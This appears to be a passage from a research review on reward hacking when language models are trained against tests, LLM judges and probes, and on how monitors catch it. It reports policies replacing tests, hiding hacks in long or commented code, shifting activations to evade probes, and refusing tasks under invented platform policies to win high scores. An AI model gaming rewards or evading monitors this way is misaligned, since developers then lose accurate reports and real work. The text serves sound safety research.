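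Before training, the Haiku judge classified only 67% of held-out samples correctly, or 84% if correct solutions that replaced the tests also count as hacks. During training, its accuracy fell to about 50%, although it still caught 85–95% of the hacks. With a catch rate of 90%, its accuracy could be 50% only if it wrongly flagged at least half of the samples that weren't hacks. Some of these false alarms were probably correct solutions with replaced tests, which a developer might well want to flag.

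Even this judge prevented hacking when the researchers used it for penalties, but the policy learned much less about programming than with the probe or the perfect monitor. Screening with the judge limited learning in the same way and usually failed to stop the hacking. Across all the monitors, accuracy correlated with programming ability after training, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At the same accuracy, screening left the policy about 2.3 percentage points better at programming, probably because its false alarms waste sound code without discouraging the policy from writing it.

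All of these comparisons rest on three runs per setting, and hacking tended either to stay close to zero or to reach 40–60%. The penalty with the 90% monitor, for instance, led to 15% hacking on average, but nearly all of it came from one run. A method that fails half the time would produce three clean runs one time in eight. If penalties and screening with the judge were equally likely to fail, both failures among the six runs would be screening runs one time in five. Over all five monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, out of 15 each. That favours penalties, but chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to them about one time in six.

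### A penalty that was too small, and too much screening

In the one penalty run that failed, the monitor kept working as designed, but the penalty was too small. A flagged hack still received 0.5 for formatting, while an undetected hack received 3.5. With 90% of hacks flagged, the average reward for hacking was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt that failed received 0.5, and most honest attempts on these problems failed, so the updates reinforced hacking.

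The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1. The monitor also wrongly penalises one in ten honest failures, which would lower their average reward to 0.1 and narrow the gap between failing and hacking. The penalty therefore has to exceed 3.75 before hacking earns less than failing. The earlier formula gives a somewhat lower threshold because it assumes that failing solutions never lose reward.

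By the same reasoning, hacking should have earned even more reward under the 70% monitor, yet none of its three penalty runs exceeded 20%. This may be due to chance, or the random penalties may have slowed the policy's learning so much that it did not discover the hack in 200 updates.

Screening failed in a different way. Suppose an update starts with 256 solutions, of which 60 are hacks and 30 are correct. A judge that catches 90% of the hacks lets 6 through. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other solutions, 28 or 29 correct ones remain, and hacks make up about a sixth of the solutions with a high reward. If it wrongly flags 80%, only 6 correct ones remain, so half of the highly rewarded solutions are hacks, although the judge still catches 90% of the hacks. The update also depends on about 45 solutions instead of 192. A few missed hacks can then shift the policy quickly, which produces more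 hacks and more screening in the next update.

In one run with the probe, the share of screened solutions rose above half before hacking took over. In a run with the judge, the judge flagged nearly every solution, and almost all of the few it didn't flag were hacks. A developer could monitor the share of flagged solutions and stop the run whenever it is unusually large.

### Signs that the policy was evading the monitor

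In the runs where the policy hacked, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten updates and the last ten. In the other runs, it fell slightly or improved. The policies may have been learning to write hacks that the monitors missed, but the drop does not prove this, because accuracy also depends on how many of the solutions are hacks, and hacking occurred in only a few runs.

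The clearest example came from a run with the judge and screening. The policy's answers grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in any other run, and the judge was right much less than half the time on the longest answers. Long answers that contained hacks were more likely to escape detection, and screening then left few other answers to compete with them. Random variation in length and the judge's poor accuracy on long answers would be enough to cause this, even if the policy had no awareness of the judge's weakness.

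The researchers also examined a training run that used a probe for screening but ended in hacking. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to compare 500 answers from the start of the run with 500 from the end, and 500 hacks the probe had caught with 500 it had missed. According to Claude's summary, the later answers and the missed hacks had more and longer comments, more expressions of uncertainty, and comments that misdescribed the code. One model's summary of another model's answers is weak evidence. A probe also doesn't read comments as a judge does, although comments may change the activations it reads.

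### Ten runs per setting

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated their earlier experiment on a larger scale in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, running each setting ten times and doubling the training to 400 updates. The results were less encouraging. With a simple penalty from either a judge or a probe, most runs still ended in hacking. The policy trained with the judge was only slightly better at programming than before training.

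The monitors in the new study were given less specific information about the hack. The judge, Qwen3 235B, received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention replacing the test function, and the probe was trained on examples of deception in unrelated settings. In the first study, the judge's instructions described the loophole, and the probe was trained on hacks of the same type. This difference probably explains much of the change, though the new study also used a different judge and longer training.

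One of the new experiments supports this explanation. It used a penalty based on another probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs without a monitor. When those three runs were repeated with the penalty, no hacking broke out and the policy showed no sign of evading the probe. In seven runs with the training problems in a different order, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the policy's activations shifted so that the probe rated the same text as less likely to be a hack. A developer can train such a probe only after seeing the hack, which limits its use against hacks that nobody has anticipated.

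The simple judge's penalty was too small to deter hacking on these problems from the start, even if the model did nothing to evade the judge. On held-out samples, Qwen3 235B caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other solutions. If those rates held in training, a hack would earn an average reward of about 1.5 after the penalty. An honest attempt would earn about 1.0 on average, given the 20% average chance of passing at the start of training.

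Evasion seems to have made the penalties less effective. Wong and colleagues again used the real tests to simulate monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy, whose errors were random. The 70% monitor suppressed hacking at least as well as the simple judge and probe penalties, and the policy learned to program at least as well, even though hacks still earned an average reward of 1.4 and honest attempts 0.2. The policy could not learn which hacks would escape this monitor because its errors followed no pattern, whereas a real judge's errors do.

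### What the judge's accuracy beforehand leaves out

A comparison of Qwen3 235B with GLM 5.1, a larger model, suggests that measuring judges' accuracy on samples is not enough to choose the best one for training. On the held-out samples, both caught 67% of the hacks, with false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 4.2% respectively. When used as a penalty judge, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training and led to less hacking. The policy trained with it solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B.

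Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but lowered GLM 5.1's. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more likely to accept comments that justified replacing the tests, much as the judge did in the Django case.

To find out how hacks escaped detection by Qwen3 235B, the researchers had a language model list features of the policy's answers, then compared how often each feature appeared in hacks with and without a judge. The table shows some features that made a hack more likely to escape detection.

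| Feature of the hack | Without a judge | With a judge | Correlation with correct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Printed test results with labels | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |
| A line that prints "All tests passed!" | 0% | 2% | −0.04 |
| Answer starts directly with the code | 90% | 64% | −0.13 |

The first three rows fit the idea that the policy learned to make its hacks look legitimate, but the correlations are so small that none of these features can explain more than a small part of the judge's errors. The last row points the other way, because hacks that started directly with the code escaped detection more often but became less common under the judge. The share of comments in the code also correlated with missed hacks (−0.12), and it fell from 33% to 26%. The judge clearly became worse at detecting hacks, but the listed features explain at most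 a small part of the decline.

What the policy learned also lowered the accuracy of other judges. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. When the researchers gave the policy's solutions to three judges that weren't used in training, their accuracy fell by 30–34%. A developer who used a second judge to check the first would therefore have noticed only some of the problem, and the real tests were a much better check.

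### Stronger penalties and easier problems

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the test reward and changed how readily the monitor flagged code. Small or rare penalties did nothing to stop hacking, and larger or more frequent ones suppressed it better. The team suggests accepting more false alarms to catch more hacks, which makes sense when the only alternative is a policy that cheats most of the time.

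However, when the penalty grew with the probe's score and was set at twice the test reward, the policy gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs. The researchers count these runs as hacking too, because the policy had optimised for a lower probe score instead of solving the problems. A developer who looked only at the number of detected hacks would have mistaken these runs for successes.

Screening did not help with judges here either. With probes, it prevented the shift in activations that penalties caused, but some policies still found hacks that the probe had always missed. This fits the simpler explanation that when flagged solutions never enter the update, a policy has less opportunity to learn what a monitor flags, although it can still learn from the hacks that the monitor misses.

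Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the researchers replaced some hard problems with easier ones, raising the share the untrained model could solve from 20% to 49%, the policy hacked in 60% of runs instead of all of them. Hacking also started about 70 updates later on average. Honest solutions earned reward more often, so the policy had more to learn from them before it found the loophole. Doubling the training to 800 updates made little difference, which suggests that the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. But developers usually want to train on hard problems, since the policy has the most to learn from them.

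The researchers also tried better judges, lower flagging thresholds and easier examples on two non-coding tasks. In one, the policy gave medical advice and could earn partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing details. On the biographies, the simple judge penalty had no effect, while the improved version lowered the hacking rate by 86 percentage points. On the medical questions, the improved judge reduced hacking by 23 points without harming performance. These results make it more plausible that the changes would help in other settings, but they are weak evidence about judges of code.

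These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, which wrote short solutions without reasoning first. A larger model could find subtler hacks, but it could also solve more problems honestly, in which case hacking would add less to its reward. The experiments also contained one known loophole, whereas a real training set may contain many that nobody has found.

### A monitor that the developers kept updating

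The Qwen Team used a monitor on a much larger scale, with agents that repair real software projects. It mainly worried about agents searching for existing repairs, because its review had linked retrieving a solution to more passes. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that compares each trajectory, including the agent's commands, network access and edits, with a list of suspicious patterns. One pattern is opening the original pull request, which contains the real repair. Each entry in the list states what evidence to look for, how the behaviour could reveal the answer, and what to do about it.

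When a trajectory matches a pattern, the penalty applies to particular parts of the agent's output rather than to the reward for the whole trajectory. After each stretch of training, the team samples new trajectories, mainly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent checks them for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list of patterns before training continues. These updates may help the monitor keep up with changes in the policy, whereas the judges in the small-model experiments stayed the same throughout.

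The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without the monitor and compared the results on three versions of SWE-bench. A "hacked" pass triggered the monitor, and a "clean" pass did not. The two rates add up to the ordinary pass rate. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
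|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| Multilingual | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| Pro | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.8 → 61.1 |

When training did not use the monitor, about 42% of all passes came from trajectories that triggered it, compared with less than 1% when training did. The ordinary pass rate fell by 7.7 points with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. During training without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could rise while the rate of clean passes fell sharply.

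The 20-point rise in clean passes may overstate how much the model improved at programming. Like the agent that Ludwig and colleagues told to work independently, the model may already have been able to solve many of the tasks where it would otherwise have looked up the answer.

A more serious problem is that the monitor that set the penalties also scored the outcome. If the policy learned a shortcut that was not on the list, its passes would count as clean. In the small-model experiments, if the judges had also scored the results, every hack the models learned to get past them would have counted as a success. The ordinary pass rate fell, which is some reassurance, because a policy that had replaced all its detected shortcuts with equally effective undetected ones should have passed just as often. But it could still have replaced some of them. An independent review of a few hundred clean passes,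 by people or by a different monitor with access to the trajectories, would give a much better idea of how many were free of shortcuts.

The Qwen Team's monitor may also have had an easier task than a judge of code. Opening a web page or looking up a commit leaves a definite record, whatever the agent writes about it. A judge has to recognise hardcoding and special-casing from the code itself, where a policy has more ways to disguise them. The patterns the team describes mostly involve access to information, so the large drop in hacked passes is better evidence about copying than about hardcoded lookup tables.

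### Developers' rules for graders and monitors

In guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, to avoid rewarding hacks, and to clean up training tasks with agents and manual review, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines support what OpenAI calls safety cases, structured arguments that training is safe enough to continue. OpenAI describes these as an aspiration, so the guidelines do not describe what it already does in every training run.

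One of the recommendations is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, known as its chain of thought, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors. A model that loses reward for stating a plan to cheat may stop stating it and cheat anyway. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which penalties based on the reasoning had this effect. They also cite newer work suggesting that penalties based only on the final output can make the reasoning less revealing, so hiding the reasoning from graders may reduce the problem without removing it.

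The rule makes hacks harder to detect. In Terminal Wrench, the judge caught only about half as many when it was given just the agent's actions. On tasks that the policy almost never solves honestly, a drop that large nearly doubles the penalty needed to deter hacking. A developer who follows the rule therefore accepts a somewhat less accurate reward to keep a source of evidence that training has not distorted.

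OpenAI uses that evidence in a separate monitoring system. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the order of events, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. The system looks for behaviour more dangerous than a lookup table: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

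Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system now covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. In September, a configuration error let a model reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This shows that monitoring can be fast enough to interrupt a training run, but not whether a policy would learn to evade the system if each alert also lowered its reward.

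According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also checks during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its example is a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. The same kind of check would be useful for a judge of code. A developer could regularly insert known hacks among the policy's solutions and measure how many the judge catches. The small-model experiments suggest that these hacks would have to come from the current policy, because a judge may still catch old hacks long after the policy has begun producing different ones.

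## Does a model trained for a judge's approval learn to exploit it?

A policy gains by avoiding a judge's flags if the judge only imposes penalties, but once the judge's score is part of the reward, it gains from anything that raises that score, even in code that already passes the tests legitimately. If the judge tends to score longer code higher, training will tend to make the code longer. The most direct evidence on code comes from the Qwen Team, which saw this happen with web pages. Experiments in mathematics, medicine and general instruction following show in more detail how training can lead a policy to exploit a judge's weaknesses, but all of them used the judge's score as the whole reward, without tests.

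### Web pages that kept growing

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, compares three judges as the source of reward for a model that writes web pages. Two static judges scored screenshots and source code without using the page, while an interactive judge operated the page in a browser. Under the static judges, the model raised its score by writing more and more CSS, which sets a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which makes it respond to the user. Under the interactive judge, page length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

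The team's instructions for its static rubric judge suggest why extra code was rewarded. The team tells the judge to look in the code for evidence that the page meets each checklist item, and states that only the code can verify dynamic behaviour. A screenshot of a closed menu doesn't show whether the menu opens, so the judge has to infer this from the JavaScript.

Suppose the task is a page that converts durations such as `1h30m` into seconds when the user clicks a button. The policy could write a conversion routine, an input check and an animation for the result, but connect them all to a button name that doesn't exist on the page. A static judge would find code for every item on the checklist, but clicking the button would do nothing. A stricter version of the team's instructions warns the judge about such missing connections, but these mistakes become harder to spot as the code gets longer.

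The Qwen Team presents the comparison as training curves, without numbers for length or score, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Some of the extra code may have added real features. If the interactive judge also produced the test scores, those scores would have been biased towards the policy trained with it.

A smaller experiment gives some independent support, because people scored the results. The team had an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus write four pages per task, used the interactive judge to select the best, and trained the model further on the selected pages. Its score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This method gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the judge than reinforcement learning does, since the judge only chooses among pages the model would have written anyway. The experiment has no comparison group trained on pages selected at random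 or by a static judge, so part of the gain may come from the additional training.

### Scoring what the page does

The interactive judge works in three stages:

- **Planning.** A program extracts a structured list of the page's buttons, fields and text, along with the keys the page responds to. A model uses this list and the task to write a complete sequence of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
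- **Execution.** A browser controlled by the automation tool Playwright carries out the actions in order. After each one, it records a screenshot, any changes to the page's structure and any error messages.
- **Scoring.** A judge model compares frames from the recording, together with the source code, against a checklist of critical requirements and details.

The team chose a fixed plan because an agent that decides each action after seeing the result of the last one costs more, and its early mistakes affect everything that follows. However, a fixed plan cannot adapt if, for example, an unexpected pop-up covers the button.

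In the duration example, the recording would show a click with no result, however much JavaScript the page contains. The policy can only raise its score for that item by making the button work, or at least appear to work during the recorded actions. The main advantage of grading behaviour is that an exploit has to change what the page does, which is much closer to what the user wants than the amount of code.

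The Qwen Team attributes the stable length to a reward that comes from behaviour instead of source code. However, the judge still reads the source code. It has little other evidence about any feature that the plan does not exercise, so extra code could still raise the score it gives.

The team's reliability checks suggest that such gaps exist. When the planner also received the checklist, ratings rose by about 15 points for pages built by Claude Opus 4.7 and for pages built by an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max. For comparison, the two models' ratings are about 40 points apart. The more targeted actions presumably revealed working features that the ordinary plans missed. Ordinary plans could also miss broken features.

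### Mathematics: which flaw does the policy find first?

Developers can look for a judge's flaws before training, but they can't tell from a list of flaws which one the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using judges that compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some of these judges mark an answer correct when it contains only a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

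Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The researchers therefore define exposure as the policy's propensity (the share of its answers that contain the flaw) times the judge's false-acceptance rate for that flaw. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per update gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per update.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each update uses 256 coding solutions and the reward depends only on the judge's verdict. In 4% of solutions, the policy adds a comment claiming that unfinished code handles every case, and the judge accepts 30% of these. In 0.5%, the policy presents a lookup table as a cache of earlier results, and the judge accepts 90% of these.

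- Comment: 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.1 rewarded solutions per update
- Lookup table: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 rewarded solutions per update

The comment has the higher exposure, and the model would probably learn to use it sooner than the lookup table, but a developer who looked only at false-acceptance rates would fix the lookup table first.

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges. On its own, the model produced the 14 flaws they studied only 19 times in about 175,000 answers. They therefore first trained it on its own correct answers mixed with examples of the flaws, and varied how common each flaw was between runs. The model went on to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that flaw from the false-acceptance rate alone would have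 been right in 6 of these runs, and from propensity alone in 2.

In these runs, the planted flaws made up about a quarter of the preparatory examples, far more than a developer would expect in real data. The researchers repeated the test with only two flaws, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one flaw and either propensity or the false-acceptance rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

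A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge trained specifically to check answers was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for its base model. But the specialised judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the base model accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the specialised judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

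In runs with planted flaws, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and none of 12 on easy problems. GRPO's normalisation may explain this difference. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of the answers to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Each successful exploit therefore affected the policy much more on hard problems. But the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

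Developers can measure exposure before they start a training run. For code, they could sample solutions from the starting policy, count how often suspicious features appear, and check how often the judge approves bad code that has them. Auditing the mathematics judges took about 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, while the main experiment took about 175 hours of computation.

Fixing the flaw with the highest exposure may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the flaw the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited a different flaw instead, only 10 and 20 updates later than in the original runs. One of these new flaws was not the one that exposure had predicted. A flaw has to do better than the policy's typical answer to spread, and the judge accepted the predicted flaw only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary output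 (30% versus 26%).

The first flaw to become common can also be replaced later. In three of the runs with two planted flaws, the second flaw had replaced the first by the end of training, after 300 updates. The judge accepted the second flaw more often, which gave it an advantage once the first appeared in most of each group. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit during training with solutions from the current policy.

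An audit can only cover flaws someone thought to look for, and the 14 in this study were crude. Some current judges rarely accept them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each flaw on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers didn't train against it. But another 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted the lone brace on 85% of problems.

### Medicine and science: judge errors and rubric gaps

A rubric should leave less room for exploitation than a single verdict, because the judge has to check specific criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests this on medical and scientific questions and separates two problems. The judge can give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric can leave out something that matters, even when the judge applies it correctly.

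To measure the first problem, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the judges' work but did not influence training. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of the Qwen model's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

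| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement was not real. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in medicine about as much as the smaller one did.

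The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy was therefore exploiting the same weaknesses more heavily rather than finding new ones.

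Code rubrics can have the same weaknesses. Suppose a criterion for `to_seconds` requires that the function add up every unit and reject malformed input. The general solution at the start of this reference adds the units correctly but accepts malformed input, returning 1800 for `1x30m`. A judge may still give it full credit because the addition is correct. Splitting such criteria into single requirements should prevent some of these errors, although the study did not test this.

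The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. The panel compared medical answers from the trained policy with answers from the same model before training. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

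The composition of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that prohibited something. The policy could earn most of the reward by adding material, and its answers did become longer and contain more incorrect claims. The researchers note that this is a correlation and that they did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

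The same panel of models judged with and without the rubric, so the disagreement between the two sets of judgments does not prove that the one without it was right. A doctor might prefer a long answer that leaves out nothing important, but the loss of factual correctness is hard to see as a matter of taste. The researchers had the computing budget for only one run per setting, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

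A code rubric that gives points for input checks, error handling, documentation and logging would have the same imbalance. Each item sounds reasonable, but together they reward a fifty-line `to_seconds` over the four-line version. Criteria against unnecessary code, like those in Raghavendra and colleagues' repository checklists, would counteract this.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't require a panel. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 updates of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Because the method measures how well the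 policy has learned the rubric, it can detect when a judge is misapplying the rubric, but not when the rubric is incomplete.

### Health and instruction following: biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias. In its system, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the total rose but the rubric score did not.

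They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task with four kinds of bias. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the update at which exploitation began and the model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 updates, before any exploitation.

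| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Good wishes to the reader | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

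Training without a bonus gave benchmark scores of 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for health, so every exploited bias reduced the policy's ability somewhat. On both tasks, the policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers. The researchers attribute this to training reinforcing the feature along with the good work, which makes it more common before the bonus has had much effect. Self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most damage. Each combination was run only once, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

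If the same holds for code, a judge's bias toward documentation or type annotations would be among the first that a policy exploits, because careful programmers use both. The exploitation would be hard to notice, since its early stages would look like real improvement.

Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 did not change the order in which the policy found the biases. This fits the earlier calculation, in which dividing by the spread of the rewards cancelled the judge's weight. Here, however, the rubric scores also varied, and the bonus size did affect the timing.

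Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, would not have revealed the problem. The policy that had learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Self-praise may have raised the first policy's score on this benchmark too.

The training records were more informative. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, compares early answers with late ones, and narrows down when the change began. It found all six cases, and its estimate of when the change began was off by 20 updates on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step by itself, each missed three cases. An increase in some feature is visible only over time, so a developer who uses a judge for code quality should at least plot basic measures over the course of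 training, such as length, the share of comments and the number of unused functions. The agent's results come from runs with one planted bias each, and several overlapping biases would be harder to separate.

### General instructions: judges that reason before scoring

Judges that reason at length did best on fixed samples of code. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared them, as sources of reward for training, with judges that give a score immediately. The tasks were general instructions, such as requests for essays and advice. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. Smaller Qwen judges were trained on its scores from 0 to 9, then supplied the reward for training several policies. The reference judge also scored the policies' answers during training.

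The table shows how closely some of the smaller judges agreed with the reference judge on fixed samples (100 is perfect agreement) and how the reference judge rated the policies trained with those smaller judges.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell in the later part of training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | also fell |
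| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | also fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

All the judges without reasoning eventually gave near-maximum scores to the policies trained against them, while the reference judge's ratings fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics written by the reference judge raised the 14B judge's agreement above that of every reasoning judge in the table, yet the policies still exploited it. Like Wong and colleagues' comparison of two monitors, this shows that a judge's performance on fixed samples doesn't predict how well it will resist exploitation in training.

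The answers themselves undercut the apparent success of reasoning judges in the last two rows. The researchers inspected over 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for an essay on habits for success, the model refused and claimed that a platform policy prohibited writing. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned this kind of request. It used the same approach throughout the sample. The reference judge gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter the trick.

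A plausible explanation is that the small judges had learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so an answer that fooled one also fooled the other. Results for the judge that learned to reason by trial and error fit this explanation, because the policies trained against it exploited it without gaining the reference judge's approval.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. This put the small policy ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, invented extra requirements that only its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's requirements.

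These results show that a separate judge is a limited safeguard. The panel in the medical study exposed errors in the training judge that its own scores could not reveal, so developers have good reason to evaluate with a different model from the one that sets the reward. But a different model can share the same weakness. Here, reading a handful of answers would have shown that the policy was refusing to write essays. The reference judge's ratings rose slowly until about update 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, which suggests that the policy learned the trick late and that a shorter experiment would have missed it.

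Both deceived judges date from 2025, and newer models may resist this trick. However, the policy that produced the refusals had only 8 billion parameters and found a way to mislead a much larger judge by trying many answers, so a judge that is larger than the policy is not necessarily safe from it.

### What changes when the code must also pass tests

The crudest exploits in these experiments, a refusal or a lone brace, pass no tests. They would earn nothing if the reward were gated on passing the tests, but they could still earn the judge's share if the reward were a weighted sum of test and judge scores.

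Tests can also change which flaw the policy finds first. Suppose that solutions in the invented example must now pass the tests as well as win the judge's approval. The unfinished code with the reassuring comment passes 20% of the time, and the lookup table always passes. If the judge's verdict does not depend on whether the code passes, rewarded solutions with the comment fall from 3.1 to 0.6 per update, while those with the lookup table stay at 1.2, so the lookup table now has the higher exposure. An audit of a judge that works alongside tests should therefore count only flawed solutions that pass the tests.

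Tests can't counteract the judge's preferences among solutions that pass. Two versions of `to_seconds` may both be correct, one with four lines and the other with fifty lines of checks, comments and helper functions that nothing calls. If the judge grades the longer one slightly higher, training will favour it. This matters most on tasks that the policy always solves, where only the judge's grades differ. The mathematics experiments found no exploitation on easy problems, but this is weak evidence about quality grades. Those judges gave yes-or-no verdicts and accepted most ordinary answers, so the policy could gain little from an exploit, whereas a quality grade can always go a little higher.

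On hard tasks, a cheat may be the only solution that passes the tests, and the greater danger is that it also satisfies the judge. In *Steering RL Training*, some policies already seemed to be finding hacks that their monitors missed. A reward for quality would add an incentive to make those hacks look well written.

Grading behaviour helps with part of this, since running `to_seconds` on new inputs exposes a lookup table however elegant the code around it is. But readability can't be tested directly, the way a click in a browser tests a web page. An indirect test would ask another model to add a feature, such as support for days, and check whether the result works. None of these studies tried this, and it would take far more compute than reading the code once. Simpler programs can at least find unused functions and duplicated code without a judge, which would remove some of the easiest ways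 to make code look more thorough than it is.

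## Does a quality reward produce better code?

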